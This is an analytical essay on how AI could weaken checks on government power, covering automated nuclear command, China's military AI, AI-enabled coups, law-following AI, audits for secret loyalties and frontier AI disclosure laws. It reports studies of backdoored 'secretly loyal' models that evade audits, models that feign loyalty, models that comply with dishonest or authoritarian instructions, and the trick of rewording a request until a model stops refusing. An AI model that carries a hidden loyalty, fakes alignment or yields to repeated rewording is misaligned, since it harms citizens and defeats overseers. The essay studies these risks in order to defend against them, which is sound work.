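As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer to automating nuclear war than any other state. In the 1980s it introduced Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system, who would then have to decide whether to fire.

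Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the final decision to a human. It was meant to make retaliation possible even if an American first strike killed the leadership, so it served the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma. Soviet leaders had reasons to distrust their armed forces, but if that had been their main worry, they probably would not have built a system that could give a fairly junior officer the power to order nuclear retaliation.

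Leaving a person in the process could prevent a mistaken launch. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A fully automatic system that acted on the same warning would have launched.

A ruler might also automate to frighten an enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. They told some participants that a computer would carry out the threat automatically. This made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would attack, and the politicians 9 points more willing to back down. The politicians did not on average find the automated threat more believable, so perhaps they were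 more willing to back down because they were less sure what a computer would do.

Schwartz and Horowitz think such a threat could be more credible from an autocrat known to distrust the military. It could also be a bluff, and enemies would struggle to tell because no government would let them inspect the software. An autocrat's announcement that a machine controls the missiles would be poor evidence that this is true.

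### China's purges and its AI wish list

Present-day China is the best test of whether distrust leads to automation. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a Georgetown University report, examines more than 9,000 requests for AI-related products that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for decision-support systems, which analyze information and suggest what commanders should do. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees these as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

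*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the same three researchers, makes the stronger claim that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it.

A leader who thinks officers are incompetent may want machines that advise them, while one who thinks they are disloyal may want machines that bypass them. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* is mostly about competence, since few Chinese officers have seen combat. It also suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could lead the PLA's leadership to seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyalty. This is a forecast, and the essay warns that political risk and unreliable systems would get in the way.

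Xi Jinping has acted like someone who distrusts his officers. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone, leaving only Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent occupants. Lim sees the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as two responses to the same problem, an army whose competence Xi does not fully trust.

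Xi's distrust of his officers is consistent with the PLA's requests, but that does not show that one caused the other. Xi removed the commission's last two experienced commanders in January 2026, more than a year after the latest of the requests. The requests also exclude anything classified and were mostly for small projects, often lasting three to six months, so they show what the PLA wanted to try but not what it would rely on in a war. The essay quotes no request that gives distrust as a reason, and it notes that many of the projects resemble American ones, including a Pentagon program that uses AI to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Competition between the two countries is the simpler explanation for the similar systems, since only China has just purged its high command.

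The PLA's own newspaper rejects the idea that machines should replace commanders. Lim searched PLA Daily articles from 2018 to mid-2026 for phrases about AI and command. Articles that explicitly left the final decision to a human rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, proportionally a little faster than articles mentioning AI, which rose from 967 to 2,513. The usual argument was that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

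Lim concludes that if Xi is replacing commanders with AI, he is doing it against the institution's stated position. But the newspaper belongs to the commission Xi chairs, so it may be stating his position. Or it may be printing what officers want to hear while the army buys something else. Official newspapers are not a very good guide to what a government will do in an emergency.

China may be using technology mainly to help senior officers supervise junior ones. According to Small Wars Journal, PLA analysts know that their centralized command is vulnerable if communications fail. The PLA's solution seems to be giving senior officers a better view of the battlefield instead of letting junior officers decide more for themselves. A distrustful leader would want this, but it moves decisions to senior officers rather than to machines.

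### A machine the ruler cannot inspect

A ruler who replaces an officer with an AI system has to trust the people who build and maintain it. They might train it to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests. A ruler who suspects a general can tap the general's phone and question the general's rivals, but finding out what a large AI model would do in a coup is much harder.

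Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Perimeter followed fixed rules, whereas people may not understand how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions. They also expect most leaders to be reluctant to give up personal control of such important decisions. Xi may be one such leader, since he and President Joe Biden agreed informally in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The promise is hard to verify, but a ruler who wanted machines in charge because he distrusted his generals would be unlikely to make it.

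Distrust can also make military AI less effective. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that AI needs good data and clear human judgment about what to do with its predictions. A system can forecast rain, for example, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Companies can often supply both because they work with stable markets, shared standards and enforceable contracts. War is much less orderly, since enemies lie, conditions change and people on the same side disagree about their goals. Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful in the parts of an army that most resemble a civilian office, such as logistics and personnel.

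Lindsay was writing in 2023, and AI can now do far more than he expected and may be able to handle much messier problems. But a more capable model still needs true information about the army it is helping to command, and somebody still has to choose the war's aims. A ruler who purges experienced officers loses people who could provide that information and choose those aims.

The PLA's leaders know that frightened units exaggerate. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results." Yet Lim found no PLA Daily article connecting the pressure to misreport with the quality of the data that military AI would use. Misreporting has less effect on software that tracks submarines, which mostly uses sensor data, than on software that advises on whether the army is ready for war, which depends on what officers admit. The systems most likely to appeal to a leader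 who distrusts officers would therefore still rely heavily on those officers' reports.

CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* adds that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit how well it can use such systems, presumably because quick advice helps an officer little if he has to wait for permission to act on it.

A ruler who distrusts his generals might find AI more useful for watching them than for replacing them. Lindsay thinks AI suits censorship and surveillance in autocracies especially well, because the state already collects the data, privacy laws are weak and the regime agrees on what it wants.

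### Democracies in a hurry

Elected governments have also tried to automate military decisions, usually to save time. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly with space-based weapons. The system would have had to track and intercept the missiles faster than people could direct it. David Parnas, a computer scientist advising the program, resigned in protest. According to Lindsay, Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was for, and that the war might last only 30 to 90 minutes, too short to fix mistakes.

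The pressure for speed is stronger now. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a Pentagon memo of January 2026 that called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. The memo set out plans to use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution," the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Israel's Lavender system, which a later section describes, also comes from a democracy. Both governments wanted faster targeting for reasons other than fear of a coup.

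Democracies can also concentrate power over weapons. In the US, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear strike. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) note that several nuclear-armed states give this authority to a single political leader, while a two-person rule is common throughout the rest of the chain of command. Two-person rules therefore restrain junior officers much more than presidents.

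The usual justification is again speed, because Russian missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour. The people who carry out the order still provide some protection. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that the military could refuse an illegal order, though he could not say exactly what would happen next.

The nuclear record therefore only weakly supports the claim that distrust leads rulers to automate. A better explanation seems to be the need to act before an enemy does, which affects democracies and autocracies alike. An elected government in a close military race might well give AI more control than a suspicious autocrat who felt safe from attack.

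### How AI differs from a warhead

A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody fires it, so preventing its use mostly means withholding something, such as a code, a part or an order. An AI agent may act thousands of times a day, so "never without permission" has to cover every action it could take. An officer who receives no orders can safely leave a warhead in storage, but an AI system that controls air defenses may not be able to stop safely during an attack.

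Leaders also know when they are delegating control of a nuclear weapon, because soldiers have to assemble and move it. An army could delegate decisions to AI without anyone choosing to. Inexperienced officers might start by checking each of the AI's recommendations, find that most are right, and eventually approve them all without checking. The newspaper could still truthfully report that a human commander made every decision. Narang's question of when a state gives up control would then have no clear answer.

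India's method of keeping the parts in different agencies also works less well for AI, since an insider can copy a model much more easily than a warhead. The two-person rule is easier to apply to AI. A government could require two separate teams to approve any change to a military model, which would make it harder for one engineer to give it a secret loyalty. The government could also test the model every day, whereas nobody has ever tested a full nuclear retaliation. Parnas's objection would still apply if the tests did not resemble the war.

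Feaver's always/never dilemma doesn't account for leaders who give terrible orders. A perfectly obedient machine would solve the dilemma, but it would also fire on protesters when told to. Soldiers sometimes refuse terrible orders, and so do the civil servants whose work AI is also starting to do.

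## What happens to checks on a government when AI does its staff's work?

In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of hundreds of President Richard Nixon's political opponents and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, and they agreed to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe, and no court or committee had to intervene.

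Constitutions rely on government staff to check a leader's power, though they rarely mention this. A leader's orders need many people to carry them out, and any of them may refuse, delay or tell someone. Courts and legislatures depend on these people too, because they can act only on abuses they know about. If AI systems could have opened the tax investigations that the Nixon White House wanted into its political opponents, it would not have needed the cooperation of Johnnie Walters, the IRS commissioner.

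### Two hundred officials or five

Suppose carrying out an unlawful order takes 200 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all 200 comply without reporting it is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. If five people with the same 2% chance direct AI systems that do the rest of the work without objecting, the chance rises to about 90%.

The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. But officials watch one another, so one resignation may lead to others, and a frightened office may produce none. Suppose that half the time everybody is too frightened to object, and the rest of the time each person has a 4% chance of objecting. The average is still 2%, but the order gets past all 200 people about half the time. Leaders also choose their staff. If, after a purge, each of the 200 has only a 0.2% chance of objecting,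 the order gets past them all 67% of the time.

| Each official's chance of objecting | All 200 officials comply | All five comply and AI does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, independently | 1.8% | 90% |
| 0% half the time, 4% otherwise | 50% | 91% |
| 0.2% after a purge | 67% | 99% |

AI therefore weakens this check most where officials were willing to object. The calculation also holds only if one objection is enough to stop an order, and often it is not. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led his troops into the city.

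There is some experimental evidence that people refuse dishonest instructions more often than AI does. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. Some of the agents were people, who earned more if they followed the instructions, and some were AI models. In this experiment and a similar one about taxes, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and refusing to misreport a die roll is much less risky than refusing a president. But the results suggest that an organization loses some of its resistance to dishonest orders when it replaces people with software that has no particular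 reason to refuse.

### Refusals, leaks, speed and blame

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) describe four risks of AI in the executive branch. The most obvious is that fewer subordinates would refuse unlawful orders. Federal employees who refuse to break the law have some legal protection, and those who obey may face prosecution under a later president. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that the government's systems will, by default, put obedience to the president first.

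Leaks would also become rarer. The My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed all became public because somebody inside the government spoke up. The government will build its AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may give those systems the most controversial work.

The speed of AI systems is a risk because courts prefer to stop unlawful acts before they do harm. If the systems finish an operation in minutes, a judge can only award compensation afterwards. Compensation is hard to win from the federal government, and it may be no use to someone whose losses aren't only financial.

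The remaining risk is that nobody can tell who is responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI agent hacking a rival politician without revealing that it works for the government. Officials can also blur responsibility openly, by saying that the AI made the decision.

In April 2025 the Trump administration canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, two young staffers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group, controlled the selection. They had no background in the humanities or in government, and they ignored the grant agency's expert review. One of them asked ChatGPT whether each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining the term. The agency's acting chairman did not think an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Soviet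 Jewish writers did, but DOGE canceled its grant anyway. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* adds that DOGE itself put the chairman's signature on the cancellation letters.

The government argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026).

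AI was not essential here, since two people with a keyword search could have done much the same. The case shows how few people a government needs once it stops using its experts. Responsibility was also fairly easy to assign, because the plaintiffs could question both men under oath. That would have been harder if an official had given AI agents only a general goal and they had chosen the grants.

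Vague goals may also tempt officials to ask for things they would not put in writing. In another of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and only about 15% were when they could set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit."

### The unitary artificial executive

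According to the unitary executive theory, which some American lawyers hold, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone in the executive branch. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that whatever its legal merits, the theory has never been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Even a diligent president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, and career officials can delay a directive, misread it or not know what the president wants.

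Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks AI could remove these limits by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would then run every memo and draft rule through it to check for agreement with the president's views. On subjects where the president had never formed a view, such as wetlands permits or organic labels, the model would predict one. DOGE did something cruder in 2025 when it used one of Meta's models to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

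AI would also give the president more ways to use this control. Rozenshtein expects it to bring more emergencies, more persuasive government messaging, and national security operations too fast and secret for anyone to review. It could also let the government enforce the law against nearly every violation. Congress has written many harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore most minor violations, so a system that caught every visa overstay would punish people more than Congress intended.

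Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, thinks the flow of information in the other direction, up to the president, will matter more. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), he expects presidents to have their own model in the Oval Office, which would draw on data from every agency and advise them directly. Few laws would restrain it, because most limits on government AI are executive orders or agency directives that do not bind the president. He warns that a model that tends to flatter its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government. Such a model would also be the kind of adviser Harari fears, with few officials left to contradict it.

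The law is moving in the direction Rozenshtein fears. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that the administration has also made some career posts at-will, so the people in them can be fired without the usual procedures and appeals. These changes presumably make officials less likely to object, even in offices that use no AI.

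AI use is also spreading in the federal government. As of April 13, 2026, agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning they can influence a decision with legal or material consequences for a citizen. Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. These counts don't show how much work the AI does in each use. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, so for now Rozenshtein's warning is mostly about what agencies could build next.

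### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power around. It describes three ways advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country without those people's help.

Leaders could openly insist on AI that obeys them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. If the head of state then orders a coup, the robots may carry it out.

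Another route is to build a secret loyalty into an AI model, and the head of an AI company is probably best placed to do it. Once AI does most of the company's research, the chief executive could tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model would help build a successor with the same loyalty, and so on until the army bought one, without any other person having to know.

The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep to themselves a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They could use it to take over the army's systems, build weapons secretly, or outmaneuver their opponents in ordinary politics. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties easier to hide, since auditors would have weaker tools than the people they were auditing.

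A coup would not require a fully automated army. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and, for the first two routes, governments or armies that rely on it heavily. AI has improved a great deal since April 2025, especially at hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots. Forethought's argument, like Katzke and Futerman's about a race to superintelligence, depends heavily on whether one group gets far ahead of everyone else.

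A leader could also carry out a coup using AI that engineers don't yet know how to control. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, the public would first lose control of the government to the leader, who could later lose it to the AI.

### Would an AI refuse?

The most direct remedy is to give AI systems the same duty to obey the law that human officials have. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) sets out a proposal by O'Keefe and others that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the person giving the orders. The proposal builds on agency law, which holds employees responsible for breaking the law on an employer's behalf.

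Current models refuse some of these requests. In March 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, such as designing a surveillance system to use against protesters. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* reports that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for a routine change to software that plainly had an authoritarian purpose, all five nearly always complied. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what the database was for.

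This is a serious weakness, because officials who want help with repression rarely say so. They ask for a spreadsheet or a software fix. Human clerks who see only one piece of a project may also miss its purpose, though they may learn it by talking to each other. Newer models seem to be better. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had begun to use the test in training and that its next model did better on it.

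A government can also change how a model behaves without retraining it, by writing a system prompt, which is an operator's standing instructions to the model. *AuAu* (2026) gave 17 models a simple authoritarian system prompt, and only two proved robust. A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian it was. Köbis and colleagues found that the best way to stop their models cheating was to add an explicit prohibition to the end of the user's message, but in a government the person writing that message may be the one who wants to cheat.

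An official may also get around a model's refusals by asking repeatedly. If a model refuses an unlawful request 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an official who tries ten different wordings has about a 40% chance that the model will comply at least once. A human lawyer would remember the earlier attempts. Developers could partly address this problem by logging refusals and sending them to somebody outside the official's control.

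The law is also often unclear. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of military decision-making, argues that refusing explicit violations may not be enough, because real conflicts involve many ambiguous cases. In a constitutional crisis, the president's lawyers might tell an AI that an order is legal while a court says it is not. Developers would have to decide in advance which of them the AI should believe. The court is the obvious choice, but the AI can't rely on it if it has not yet ruled.

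Obedience to the law can also be a fault in an AI, because a law-following AI would do little to restrain an autocrat who writes the laws. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

Finally, a leader who dislikes what a model refuses to do can look for another model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which a later section covers, began over limits the company wanted on the use of its AI. A government can run an open-weight model without asking its maker. Law-following AI therefore works best when the law requires the government to use it, and somebody has to pass and enforce that law.

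### Asking Congress first

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) accepts that the law will always have gaps and that capable AI systems will be good at finding them. It proposes that Congress name "Protected Use Cases," perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Using advanced AI in these areas would be illegal unless Congress approved the particular system.

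The president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. Congress would then negotiate changes and vote on an ordinary bill. It could set an expiry date, limit the scale at first, or make approval lapse if the executive broke the conditions. Agencies could test prototypes without approval, and narrow AI tools would be exempt. Officials who deliberately broke the rule, and companies that helped them, could face criminal penalties.

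O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system does the work of a whole department, its character matters at least as much as the department head's. Legislators can also judge a particular candidate more easily than they can define good character.

This approach requires many separate approvals to start a dangerous system, which seems right for the reasons given earlier. Expiry dates are important because they return the decision to Congress. Without one, Congress would have to pass another law to withdraw its approval, and the president could veto that law.

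O'Keefe admits that Congress is gridlocked and may not understand what it is approving, and he suggests a new office of technical experts with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. He still thinks automating the executive branch without more oversight from Congress would be disastrous. Gridlock would at least leave the prohibition in place, so the executive would have to persuade Congress before it could act. Getting the prohibition passed is a bigger problem, since presidents can veto limits on their own power. Even with the prohibition, congressional approval might be a formality if the president's party controlled both houses.

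The list of uses would also leave gaps. Humanities grants would probably not be on it, so DOGE could still have done what it did. AI companies release new models every few months, so agencies would push to be allowed to upgrade without another vote. O'Keefe would let Congress decide in advance which changes to allow, but nobody can be sure that a better model in the same software will behave the same way.

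### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. If each supplier has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of selling the army a model with a secret loyalty, an army with one supplier has a 5% chance that all its AI is compromised. With three suppliers that each provide a third, that chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third is compromised rises from 5% to 14%. Compromising a third could still be dangerous, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power.

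Using several suppliers is still better than using one if their systems can watch and resist one another. It helps less if the suppliers all used the same company's AI to write their software, because their systems could then share a hidden flaw. It doesn't protect against systems openly designed to be loyal to the president, since every supplier would build to the same specification.

The suppliers also share a powerful customer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The executive branch also grants export licenses for chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products agencies may buy. Companies that depend on an administration in these ways learn to guess what it wants, even when no one asks them to do anything improper.

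### Who audits the auditor's boss?

Finding a secret loyalty is difficult even for an honest auditor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, to have one. The models learned to encourage extreme acts such as political violence, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. They did this in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions and almost never in others.

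Lamerton and Roger then tested the models as an outside auditor might, by talking to them. An auditor who did not know which politician was involved found nothing with five standard techniques, even when the auditor knew what triggered the behavior. Once the auditor knew the politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in at most five of 30 attempts, and in at most one of 30 when harmful examples made up an eighth or less of the training data, which is more realistic.

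An auditor still has some chance of finding such a loyalty, because the list of people for whom somebody might corrupt a government's AI is fairly short, and the auditor can try each name many times. Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read random samples could pick out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. These results come from small models with a crude loyalty, and a company with something to hide could withhold the incriminating data. Even so, the results suggest that auditors need to see how a company made its model.

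In the United States, the bodies best placed to demand this access belong to the executive branch. They include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. The Foundation for American Innovation expects them to look hard for models loyal to a company or a foreign government, because the president would want to know about them. They have no such reason to look for models loyal to the president. The access would also let officials press a company to change how its model behaves.

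The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which already audits agencies for Congress. Nonprofits could start now by evaluating the commercial models that congressional staff use. AI companies might welcome this, since a company under pressure from the White House to add a hidden loyalty could truthfully reply that an outsider would probably notice it.

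An independent auditor would also need to know that the government was running the tested model. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them, and keeping copies in several places. This would catch secret retraining but not a new system prompt, which was enough to change most of the models in *AuAu*. The auditor would also have to inspect the system prompt, which the government may call secret.

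### When officials resist an elected government

Officials who resist orders, whom this section has so far presented as heroes, may also frustrate voters. Someone who chose a president to cut immigration, or to tighten pollution rules, may not want officials to stall because they disagree. The Washington Examiner calls bureaucrats slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, and says voters agreed with Trump about this.

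The calculation about 200 officials applies to lawful orders too. If each official has even a 0.5% chance of obstructing a lawful policy they dislike, there is a 37% chance that none of the 200 will obstruct it. Officials are unelected, and some are wrong about the law.

Hall raises a similar objection to AI that refuses government requests. A request to "streamline content moderation" could be ordinary administration or censorship, depending on facts the model doesn't have. A private company that trains its models to refuse such requests is in effect overruling an elected government.

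The best reply is that reporting a policy is different from obstructing it. A leak may embarrass a president carrying out a lawful policy, but it usually doesn't stop the policy. It does much more harm to a plan that depends on secrecy. Governments could therefore let AI remove a lot of ordinary delay while ensuring that someone outside the executive can see what the AI does. I would be wary of any plan that speeds up the work before outsiders can see it, which is roughly what will happen if agencies buy the AI now and wait for Congress to create an auditor.

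AI could also strengthen the bodies that oversee the executive. Caputo argues that governments have long needed experts to deal with complicated problems, but that the experts' work is too complicated for courts, legislators and the public to check. One review of an American air pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and changed a single number. AI could search such a record with little effort and show a judge or a committee which assumptions the decision depends on. Caputo would also require agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests and updates, and would have courts defer only to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

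Using AI for government work may also leave better records, because instructions to an AI system can go straight into a log, while an official's spoken orders may go unrecorded. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically send updates to Congress or comply with court orders. These are good ideas, but the executive is likely to benefit from AI first because it has one leader and many more tasks to automate, while Congress has 535 members who disagree about what information they want.

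### Do autocrats lose a check too?

Autocracies have few formal checks, so the people who carry out orders may be the main restraint on the ruler. In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within days. Forethought says its account of coups also applies to autocracies, although it designed its remedies for democracies.

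*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers agreed to share power. Part of the reason seems to be that they needed citizens to fight, pay taxes and do skilled work, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. If machines can do the fighting and the work, rulers have less reason to share power. Oil states are a partial comparison, since governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But those governments still need people to protect them, and a ruler with enough capable AI might not.

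In the calculation above, AI makes less difference where officials are already frightened or the ruler has purged them, as in many autocracies. Losing reluctant officials could still matter more there, because a democracy would still have elections and courts. State control might then become stronger, while citizens lose one of their last protections against the ruler.

The ruler would still depend on whoever maintains the AI, and one engineer on a team of five can do more damage than one clerk among 200. Most autocracies cannot build frontier models, so they would have to buy them or download open-weight ones. Downloaded models usually come without their training data, and Lamerton and Roger found that a secret loyalty was easiest to detect in that data.

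## Can legislatures and outside inspectors see what an AI system is doing?

Companies normally keep their training data private, so an auditor needs their permission to search it for evidence that a model has a secret loyalty. Legislatures and regulators have the same problem on a larger scale, because they can act only on what somebody tells them or lets them inspect.

"Transparency" can mean publishing information, reporting it to a regulator, or letting an inspector examine the system. Publication mostly serves public control, since voters, reporters and rival companies can all use the information. A confidential report to a regulator serves state control, but the public doesn't see it. The kind of control an inspection serves depends on whom the inspector answers to. An inspector who reports only to the company's managers may help them fix the system, which improves technical control,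 but the government and the public learn nothing.

Inspectors with access can also find things that a company leaves out of its own publications and reports, either because they would embarrass the company or because it has not noticed them.

### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report when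 they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty for each violation can be up to $1 million.

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also be a critical incident, even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could spend a long time disputing whether it does.

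The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk." Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for those reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. But the duties are designed for models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how they apply to a model still in testing.

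The US government reviews models before release only if their developers agree. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff test a model and tell the developer what they found, but the agreements give the center no power to delay a release. After the June order against Anthropic's models, a company might wonder whether refusing a review would have consequences.

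### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925) would set up a federal system of disclosure and inspection. Its incident rule is much stricter than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was injured, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The office of Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's main sponsor, had proposed 15 days in a draft a month earlier. But the bill does not define loss of control, so Anthropic could have argued that its models were following instructions when they entered real systems, since those instructions described a simulation.

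The inspection rules would apply only to "very large" developers, those that in the previous three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private inspector with a federal license. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would issue the licenses.

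The inspector could demand unredacted records, interviews and access to systems, including for models that the company only uses internally. At least every six months, the inspector would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw the findings. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the inspector would have seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough. If the inspector found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend work on the model, at first for up to 45 days.

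| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation per day |
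| Outside inspection | Not required | Commission may demand access | Licensed inspector, for the largest developers |

Congress would see little of this information. From 2028 it would receive a yearly summary of incidents, anonymized and aggregated, so a committee could learn that four losses of control had occurred but not whose models were involved. Members would get copies of emergency orders within three days, after someone else had already decided what to do. The public would get redacted versions of the inspectors' reports.

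State attorneys general could also request the reports, and could sue a developer if the federal government did not. This is a useful second check because the president cannot fire them. In exchange, states could no longer impose their own new duties on developers in these areas. That restriction would probably displace most of SB 53's disclosure rules.

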